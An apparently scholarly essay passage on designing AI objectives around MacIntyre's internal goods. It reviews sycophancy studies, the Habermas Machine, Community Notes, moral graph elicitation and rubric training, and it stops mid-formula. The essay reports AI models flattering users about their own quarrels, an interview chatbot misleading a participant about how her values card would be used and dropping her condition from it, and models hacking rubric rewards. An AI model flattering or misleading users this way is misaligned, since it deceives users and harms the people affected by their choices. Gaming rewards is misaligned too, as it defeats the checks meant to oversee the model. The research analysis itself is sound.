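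OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the user trials look good. The second change seems the most valuable, because it gives weight to the judgment of people who have learned to recognize good behavior in a model. The company also planned trials in which volunteers would give direct feedback, though volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users do.

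OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users tire of flattery or notice a mistake it led to. It would help less when a user stays satisfied for years with an adviser that never disagrees.

### Advice after a quarrel

OpenAI says it had not appreciated how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what flattery does to such advice, looking at approval of the user's actions as well as agreement with the user's statements. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong," a model can disagree and still flatter the user by replying that they did the right thing.

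Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 leading models with people. The models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

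Two experiments with 1,604 people then measured the effects. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

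| Effect of the flattering model, compared with the other model | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologizing or changing one's own behavior. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, which is the study's evidence for dependence. The effects hardly changed when the researchers accounted for personality and attitudes to AI, so they weren't confined to unusually gullible people. They may have occurred because the flattering model mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view.

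The experiments measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they later apologized. Every group received advice, so part of the difference may come from the other model encouraging people to make peace. In the second experiment, nobody heard the other side of the participants' quarrels, and some participants may have been right. Newer models may also flatter less than the 11 that Cheng and colleagues tested. But for a designer, the main result doesn't depend on the particular model. People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to mend a relationship, so a reward built from those ratings would favor such replies.

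### Whether users are the best judges

Some people want company from a chatbot more than advice. Cheng and colleagues cite figures showing that 30% of teenagers talk to an AI instead of real people for serious conversations. Any who say it comforts them have a strong reply to MacIntyre. Loneliness is a feeling, and nobody can judge better than the lonely person whether it has eased. A philosopher may be right that this relief should not be called friendship and still give the person no reason to stop. If a company wants only to ease loneliness, asking people how lonely they feel, and asking again some months later, comes close to measuring the good itself. Daily use would be a worse measure, because a rise could come from the loneliest customers.

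The reply is weaker for friendship, because a friendship involves two people. MacIntyre thinks people become competent to judge a practice's goods by taking part in it, so on his view the friend on the other side of a quarrel is as competent as the user. A thumbs-up records only the user's opinion. Cheng and colleagues' participants were good judges of whether they felt supported, but they had heard only their own side, and the flattering model did little to present the other side.

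MacIntyre also draws on Jane Austen for a distinction that applies well to flattery. Aristotle described a virtue of agreeableness, which in MacIntyre's reading a man practices out of honor and expediency. Austen considered this only an imitation of a virtue she called amiability, which requires real affection for people. Agreeable and amiable people are both pleasant company, so they can look the same for a long time, and a rating given after a pleasant conversation won't distinguish them. They differ when affection requires saying something unpleasant.

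Real friends flatter each other too, and MacIntyre doesn't demand bluntness. He notes that many people learn not to tell the truth to great-aunts who invite them to admire a new hat, and he regards this as one of many codes by which societies acknowledge truthfulness. But a compliment on a hat does the aunt little harm. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly is usually about to act on the answer, and what they do will affect that friend.

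Honesty of this kind is risky. MacIntyre holds that if people say they care about someone but won't risk any harm for that person's sake, their care is in question. A friend who says "you were wrong" takes such a risk, because it might end the friendship. A company takes a similar commercial risk when it releases the less flattering model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, users rated the more flattering model's responses 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

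Designers could look for evidence beyond the conversation. A few weeks after a chatbot gives advice about a quarrel, the company could ask the user whether the two people have talked and how their relationship is now. In a research study, it could also ask the other person. These answers would have revealed much of the harm that the thumbs-up ratings missed. But it would still be dangerous to reward a chatbot simply for the number of reconciliations, because some people ask about a partner they would be right to leave.

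## Democratic deliberation and the reward for agreement

Citizens who disagree about a law still have to live under it together. Deliberation is the practice of settling such disagreements by argument. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* describes deliberative democracy as requiring collective decisions to rest on public reasoning among free and equal citizens. MacIntyre counts politics in Aristotle's sense as a practice, and deliberation is a large part of it.

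Suppose a group is discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members give their reasons and hear one another's. They answer to one another, so a member asked "why not 15?" has to reply or think again. They may come to understand an opponent's worry without sharing it, and they make the decision together. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research*, which draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, similarly describes people questioning claims, asking for reasons and revising their interpretations together.

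These goods seem to be internal by MacIntyre's tests. A lobbyist can get the voting age changed without listening to anybody, but nobody can become answerable to fellow citizens that way. These goods are also hard to measure. Agreement is much easier, and the designers of two well-known systems have used forms of it as the systems' objective.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher, writes statements for groups of people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it from two language models and trained it to maximize the group's endorsement (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

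About five people each spend five minutes privately writing a paragraph on a question such as the voting age. One model uses these paragraphs to draft 16 possible group statements. The other, a reward model, takes one participant's paragraph and one draft, and produces a score for how much that participant would agree with the draft. It learned to do this from earlier participants' rankings. If two drafts score a and b, the predicted probability that the participant prefers the first is:

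1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The software uses the scores to predict how each participant would rank the 16 drafts, then combines the rankings in a simulated election using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose three of the five participants want to lower the voting age, and three drafts propose this in slightly different words. Each of the three prefers a different version. A fourth draft, which keeps the age at 18, is the first choice of the other two participants. If only first choices counted, the fourth draft would win with two votes to one for each of the others, even though three of the five participants like it least. In paired comparisons it loses 3 to 2 to each of the other drafts, so near-copies don't split the vote.

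An earlier version of the system added up how strongly each participant would agree. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that participants could exploit this method by exaggerating their opinions. A ranking gives everyone's preferences the same weight.

The participants then rank several of the machine's winning drafts themselves. Each writes a private criticism of the group's favorite, the machine drafts revisions based on the criticisms, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

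### What the experiments found

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random as the mediator. These mediators received training and were promised a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

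The criticisms were useful. Participants chose the revised statement over the original in 64 to 68% of cases. In a separate experiment, they also ranked revisions based on their criticisms above new drafts that didn't use the criticisms, so they weren't just favoring the latest version.

The researchers measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group split 3 to 2 scores 20 points, and one split 4 to 1 scores 60. The average rose by about eight points after deliberation, as much as if one person had joined the majority in one of every five discussions that started at 3 to 2. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds and not moving in 60%.

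Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their division didn't change. This suggests the mediation did more than expose people to other views. But these participants never replied to one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine reduces division more than a conversation would. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general.

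The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. The researchers placed each opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement, then estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. People with the minority opinion made up 29% of a group on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. The revised statements raised it to 0.36.

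A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the population, produced similar results. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

The machine's prose is now out of date because it used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, but its design may have lasted better. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the machine's success to the simulated election. They add that the small reward model outperformed a large general model of the time, mainly because it had learned from people's actual rankings.

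### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a system on X, rewards another kind of agreement. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. A simple vote would favor whichever political side had more volunteers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, instead describe a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. It predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as a sum of four terms:

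predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The general term, μ, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) nicknames the "General Mood," reflects how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater term, iᵤ, is higher for a lenient rater, and the note term, iₙ, is the note's own score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it raises the prediction when the two are on the same side. The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without any information about their politics.

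The software finds numbers that closely reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on the note term is 0.15 times its square, while the penalty on the note's viewpoint is only 0.03 times its square. In the basic version, X displays a note if its note term is at least 0.40.

In a small example, μ is 0.5, every rater term is 0, and raters have a viewpoint of +1 on one side and −1 on the other. Ten people rate each note.

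| Ratings | Note's own score | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful from all five on each side | 0.49 | 0 |
| Helpful from five on the + side, unhelpful from five on the − side | 0 | 0.50 |
| Helpful from ten on the + side, none from the − side | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Only the first note passes. The second gets no credit because its viewpoint accounts for the whole difference between the two sides' votes. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a split vote produces a large viewpoint value and a small note score.

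The third note has as many helpful ratings as the first and no unhelpful ones. Its ratings are all 0.5 above the general term, and either the note's quality or its viewpoint could explain this. Because the penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoint term, the fit with the smallest total penalty attributes about five-sixths of the 0.5 to viewpoint. The note can't pass until people on the other side also find it helpful.

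The real algorithm estimates all these numbers at once. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X has also added models and safeguards, including a limit of 0.5 on the size of a note's viewpoint.

Bridging worked better than a supermajority vote in an early survey by Wojcik and colleagues. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful, agreement fell by 22%. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes more recent studies, which found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and that 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

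Agreement across political sides therefore seems to be a good proxy for a note's accuracy and usefulness, but a correct note will stay hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes, having only people rate them, and using the ratings to improve the models as well. X opened Community Notes to AI writers that September. By June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on the system, a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed and used only 22% of all ratings.

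Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using over 108,000 ratings. Raters on the left, on the right and in the center rated the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage shrank toward the political extremes.

Even so, only 13% of the AI notes were displayed, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and notes that arrive late collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

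X now has AI writers compete to get their notes accepted. A writer's hit rate is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500. The largest AI writer predicts which posts are likely to get an accepted note, and deletes its own notes when early ratings look poor.

This saves the volunteers' time, but it also gives AI writers a reason to avoid subjects on which one side will reject any correction. The displayed notes could all be accurate while the most disputed falsehoods remain uncorrected. Human volunteers can still write notes on those falsehoods, but their notes need the same cross-party approval.

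### A feed ranked by hostility

Designers can also take an objective from social science and apply it to a whole feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, or hostility to the other party. For ten days, it moved these posts down the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants and up the feeds of others.

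Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Showing them fewer hostile posts made their feelings about 2 points warmer, and showing them more made their feelings about 2 points colder. The effect is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days and changed only the order of the posts.

Feeds usually rank posts by engagement. Warmth toward opponents is closer to mutual respect than engagement is, but a Democrat may feel warmer toward Republicans just because the feed shows fewer of their angriest posts, without having heard any of the reasons for their views.

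### Endorsement without conversation

Palomo Hernández makes a similar objection to the Habermas Machine. Participants contribute only four times, always in private, twice by writing and twice by judging statements. They never have to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. In his view this rules out deliberation from the start, because the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them. He adds that Habermas asked people to be open to agreement but did not think they had to reach it.

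His claim that the machine also can't allow a discussion to end in disagreement seems too strong. A group statement can set out where members agree and where they still differ, and people may endorse it as a fair record. His point about privacy is harder to answer. Someone who wants votes at 16 and someone who hopes to delay them could both endorse "lower the voting age once schools teach more about politics," and neither would learn the other's motive.

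Henrik Skaug Sætra objects in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the experiments tracked agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Sætra thinks much of the most meaningful democratic work happens in the friction of disagreeing in person.

In an earlier experiment, an AI assistant improved these other goods without increasing agreement. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy, so the assistant would have earned no reward for agreement.

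Adding AI to a live discussion doesn't always help, though. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities. Participants rated how heard they felt at 4.5 on average without an AI facilitator and 4.4 with either of the two kinds tested. People who already feel heard may have little to gain from a facilitator, and a dispute over immigration would be a harder test.

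### Scale, minorities and human assemblies

Tessler and colleagues, who designed the machine, accept part of the criticism in their 2026 paper. They acknowledge that private mediation may lose the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people develop face to face. They also see advantages in privacy, since people may say what they really think when nobody is there to judge them. In surveys after the original experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one.

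Their main argument is about scale. A citizens' assembly is expensive, so most people affected by its decision have no seat. The designers imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. The designers concede that simply rewarding endorsement in a very large group might produce short, bland statements with little substance.

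They point out that designers can change the voting rule to give minority groups more influence. This helps only if the reward model predicts everyone's preferences equally well, and they warn that it may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English.

The argument from scale is strong if the aim is to take more people's opinions into account, but weaker if the aim is for more people to deliberate. *Habermolt* (2026), one of the machine's successors, observes that people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, which limits how many take part. It therefore gives each user an AI representative that writes and ranks statements for them. A citizen's views could then affect the outcome without the citizen giving or hearing any reasons. People may also decline to take part because AI is involved. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey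 of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

The designers' best reply is that the machine can work alongside human assemblies. A human facilitator could edit its drafts, and participants could treat them as proposals to argue about in person after hearing from experts. Endorsement would then be a reasonable measure of the text, and the assembly could measure understanding separately. For example, each participant could explain an opponent's position in their own words, and the opponent could rate the explanation's accuracy. This test would take only a few minutes, but participants who expected it might memorize each other's slogans.

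## Writing values down from interviews

A reward for agreement doesn't capture people's reasons. Joe Edelman and his colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, think developers could instead interview people and write down their values in a fixed format. If this works, internal goods may be easier to specify than MacIntyre's remarks about chess suggest.

### From connection to revenue

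*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens to a user's wish for meaningful connection on a social network. The recommendation software records it as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Nobody can tell from these figures whether users made friends or scrolled compulsively. In MacIntyre's terms, an external good that belongs to the company has replaced a good internal to friendship.

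Edelman and colleagues partly blame how engineers and economists represent values. Engineers and economists often use preferences, which record only that a person chose one thing over another. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, but the recorded preference is the same. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction or on false information, but deciding which to exclude requires a view of what is good for people, which preferences don't supply.

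Developers also write values as free text, such as an instruction to "be helpful." Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing might help the student learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers would do some of both. The instruction doesn't specify which of these counts as helpful, so the model may respond differently each time. Research is often vague about values too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that 79% of the papers it surveyed on aligning AI with values never defined or described what values are, although 90% treated them as measurable.

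As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value," which restrict what can count as a value without choosing anyone's values for them. The name comes from a distinction in philosophy. Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that a thin word such as "bad" only evaluates, while a thick word such as "cruel" also describes. A designer could exclude mere means to other ends, such as acquiring wealth, or require that a value have some connection with human practices. The designer could also ask whether a value holds up from many standpoints, as honesty tends to, or whether it improves on an earlier value.

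To stop the loss at the level of the market, Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that pay AI companies according to how users' lives go. On The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman imagines grouping 10,000 people who use a chatbot for personal growth and paying its developer more if an independent assessor finds that they have grown. This would give the company a much better incentive than daily use does, but the assessor would still need a measure of personal growth that the company couldn't game. Edelman and colleagues list this as an open problem.

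### An interview about abortion advice

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a method called moral graph elicitation on 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*.

They define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a condition for having dinner there. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person values in the friendship.

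Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT, and a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed them about what a good answer should consider. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a choice they had made themselves, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. It then checked that these considerations mattered for their own sake and put them on a "values card." 97% of participants got a card.

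One participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, she cited the commandment against killing. Asked again, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered how scared she had been. She now thought about how others would feel, and turned to the Bible when she didn't know what to do.

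The chatbot gave her a card titled "Religious Adherence," with instructions for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs and to attend to feelings of "loyalty and blessing," among other things. She had mentioned neither feeling, and the card left out her fear and her concern for others. She approved it, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was only about ChatGPT's conversations with her, which was misleading because the purpose of the study was to collect values for a model that many people would share. She held to her condition, but the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without adding it to the card.

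In the interview, she went well beyond the slogan, which she could not have done with a vote or a thumbs-up. But the written record was a rather poor summary of what she had said.

### Asking which value is wiser

The next step is to connect the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it against something else.

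For a question about a boy who won't do his homework, one card was about instilling discipline and another about igniting curiosity. GPT-4 wrote a story in which a person moves from the first to the second after realizing that discipline was meant to serve achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a stronger motive for both. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

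To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by their links. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. D then gets credit from A, including some that A got from B, although nobody compared D with B. This helps values that few people thought of but many consider an improvement once they see them.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgments. "Religious Adherence" ended up in a branch about religion, where the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth." Under that card, ChatGPT would consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. This might give the girl better advice than a slogan from either side, but the participant who insisted on one true faith probably wouldn't call it a wiser version of her own view.

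Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. They also showed people their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their card's position was fair. In an appendix, the researchers describe this 89% as having endorsed the wiser value over their own. That is a stronger claim, because people can accept the result of a fair vote without changing their minds.

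### OpenAI's crowd-written rubrics

OpenAI has tried a simpler way of writing down people's reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries up to 20 requests each, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants ranked four responses to each request, then rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own.

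After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while a core version has up to four compatible ones for each request. In the full version, each criterion that a response meets adds this amount to its score:

average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it)

The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. Before that division, a criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. One that a single participant wrote and rated 9 contributes 9 × 1 = 9, almost as much, although nobody else saw it.

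To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, most of them from the original study, rank new responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the average ranking better, ordering 75% of pairs correctly with the full criteria and 76% with the core ones. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, which no single score could predict.

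The 75% figure may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because one of the three responses to each request was a rewrite designed to meet more of the criteria. On the four original responses, the full criteria matched the crowd's order in only 61% of pairs and the core criteria in 58%, although the same people had supplied both the criteria and the rankings. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are hard to compare.

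People can dispute a written criterion, unlike a bare ranking. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about their beliefs on being gay, the core criteria included encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Anyone who thinks a model shouldn't promote this can remove the criterion and see whether the ranking of models changes. But CoVal does not separate values from means. The criteria for the same request also included offering at least three conversation starters, which are presumably useful only if they help the parent and child talk.

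### Whether the filter finds internal goods

The filter in moral graph elicitation resembles MacIntyre's distinction, and both would usually exclude money. But the filter sorts criteria by their place in one person's life, whereas MacIntyre sorts goods by their relation to a practice. If a violinist treasures fame for its own sake and considers it part of living well, fame would pass the filter, although MacIntyre still counts it as external. A nurse who works only for the wages may check every dose carefully just to keep the job. The filter would discard this care as a means, although it is part of good nursing.

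Pooling individuals' answers can also hide differences between practices. Li observes that nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and on speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. An average of their answers might not describe either group.

The format could handle this, because every arrow in a moral graph applies to a stated context. Klingefjord and colleagues mention values specific to medicine and parenting. Their cards can also be quite precise. One card for honesty, "Epistemic Humility," is about attending to doubts that arise from the limits of one's methods, which is close to what scientists expect of each other. Another, "Embodied Authenticity," is about attending to whether one's words feel true in the body.

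But the contexts in the trial were phrases such as "When advising someone in distress," which could apply equally to a nurse, a priest or a friend. Participants also approved cards from the other two questions about as often (38.3%) as cards from the question they had chosen (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize. For MacIntyre, it would count against the values being internal goods, which make sense only within a particular practice. The cards may be closer to what he calls virtues, such as honesty and patience, which people need in every practice. The comparison of approval rates is imperfect, though, because the software had picked cards related to each participant's own.

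### Who judges and who asks

A representative sample makes sense for deciding how a public chatbot should treat people in distress, but less sense for deciding what good radiology is, if only practitioners and serious learners can judge that.

Klingefjord and colleagues answer that expertise can emerge from the process without anyone choosing the experts. As evidence, they point to "Informed Autonomy," the value expressed most often by participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people's judgments came in, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value from one question, and that value came up in only 22% of 60 conversations. Most adults can also imagine facing a decision about a pregnancy, but few can imagine reading a chest scan well enough to recognize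 a wiser way of doing it.

Edelman's distinction between values and tastes is a good reply about learners. On The Jim Rutt Show, he says that people would welcome a better value but not a better taste. Someone new to hiring may want to learn what an experienced manager looks for, but someone who likes vanilla doesn't want a mentor to teach them a better flavor. This is close to MacIntyre's view of newcomers, and it suggests that people can recognize some improvements before they can make them.

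However, the participants judged stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results, and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in which the person moves from curiosity to discipline. If a majority approved of that change too, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

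The interviewer may also change the values it is supposed to record. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model about a dilemma temporarily shifted people's priorities toward more personal concerns. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which talking with a chatbot changed people's judgments of the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The changes were still present about two weeks later. Edelman and colleagues criticize free-text methods for not distinguishing what users would say for themselves from suggestions they merely accept. The "loyalty and blessing" on the Christian participant's card raises the same problem for their own method.

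### When a model optimizes what people wrote

Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons why a moral graph should withstand optimization better than an ordinary objective. Each value applies only in its context, and contexts change during a conversation, so a model is less likely to pursue one value to an extreme. They also think their cards are closer to what people really care about than preferences or goals are. They concede that a model could still over-optimize within a single context.

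Training a model to meet a written rubric can improve what the rubric lists at the expense of what it leaves out, such as factual precision, relevance and brevity. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical experiment in which researchers trained a model this way, with a strong grader checking its answers. Leading language models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging the answers as a whole without it.

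The criteria on a list can also compete with each other. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality declined even as the total score rose, partly because training favors the aspects that the most criteria cover. For instance, a rubric with six criteria for thoroughness and one for brevity would encourage long answers. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training on the CoVal score could also produce wordy, checklist-style responses, and they recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis and research.

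*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the model never has a fixed list to exploit. Neither method can add a good that nobody thought to write down. Xia and colleagues try to infer missing criteria from which responses people or models prefer overall. This may work, but it relies on the kind of evidence that Edelman and colleagues consider inadequate.

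A values card seems open to the same failure as a rubric, because it lists things to attend to, and attention is hard to verify from a written answer. Under the curiosity card, ChatGPT should notice moments when the user's eyes light up. A chatbot that communicates only in text can't see this, but it can still write that it senses the user's excitement, and a grader using the card might reward that claim.

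### What developers have trained so far

Klingefjord and colleagues left training to future work. They had GPT-4 find the relevant cards during a conversation and use them to write its replies, which required only prompting. The funding proposal *Wise AI* describes Klingefjord's plan to produce a trained model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months, and to have crowd workers evaluate the model. The closing note on the grant records only that the money came from other sources.

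In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released a small model, *WiseLLama-8B*, which is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on artificial conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. A language model generated the considerations to attend to in each conversation, so they did not come from interviews with people. WiseLLama also labels parts of its answers with the values behind them. In the institute's example, a sentence about the rush of extreme sports is labeled with feeling "fully alive and present in the moment." The labels show users which value the model connects with a sentence, but a model could learn to attach an appropriate label to almost any sentence. WiseLLama has no accompanying paper.

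Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical," with few existing implementations. A small experiment within a single practice might be the most useful next step. Researchers could interview experienced nurses, train one model on their values cards and another on their ordinary preferences between answers, and then ask other nurses who had never seen the cards which model gave better advice.

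## Rewarding how an action is done

A values card lists what a model should attend to while it writes an answer. Peli Grietzer, who works between AI alignment, philosophy and the humanities, proposes a training target that covers everything a model does. His essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) argues that developers should reward a model mainly for how well it performs each act by the standards of the activity the act belongs to, and much less for what the act might bring about later. The essay is the fullest attempt yet to turn MacIntyre's idea of a practice into a training target.

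Grietzer begins by claiming that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. By "goals" he means final states that someone chooses first and then finds the most efficient way to reach. A mathematician has no such final state in mind for mathematics. She tries to do good mathematics and expects it to lead to more. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly." People who follow it advance mathematics by doing good mathematics and spread kindness through kind acts.

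A scientist who is certain of her theory could write papers in its favor, or she could bribe reviewers and slander her rivals. If she cares only about how many people believe the truth, the bribes may look like the better plan. Grietzer reads *On Fraud*, by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, as showing that a community of such scientists would predictably behave this way. But the scientist may be wrong, and a bribed reviewer won't find out. Someone who promotes science only by doing science has to put the theory in front of colleagues who can refute it. Grietzer calls this a filter, and it would be at least as useful for an AI system whose designers aren't sure they gave it the right objective.

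### Good work that leads to more

Grietzer bases his account on Tao's essay about good mathematics. On his reading, excellent mathematics builds on earlier excellent work and tends to lead to later excellent work. It also usually has qualities that are easier to judge separately, such as elegant proofs or clear exposition.

Grietzer then adds his own requirement that the most excellent mathematical action a person could take must also be roughly the best one for the future of mathematics. He calls this the material efficacy condition, and thinks that without it "mathematical excellence" wouldn't refer to anything. He compares only mathematical actions, because robbing a bank to fund a research institute might do more for mathematics than proving any theorem. Even among mathematical actions, the most excellent one is roughly the best for the subject only in ordinary circumstances. If a billionaire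 promised $100 billion to mathematics on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would be the best thing Lurie could do for the subject, but it would still be poor mathematics.

MacIntyre also thinks that people become more able to excel by trying to excel, but Grietzer makes this a causal claim that could be tested against evidence. Thurston's theorems about foliations are a hard case for that claim, because they were excellent by most ordinary standards and yet drove mathematicians away from the subject. Grietzer could answer that they fell short of full excellence because so few people went on to build on them. This is plausible, but it implies that nobody could have scored the theorems correctly when they appeared.

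### A cap on the future

Grietzer's decision rule adds two numbers:

value of an act = quality of the act + value of the expected quality of the system's later acts

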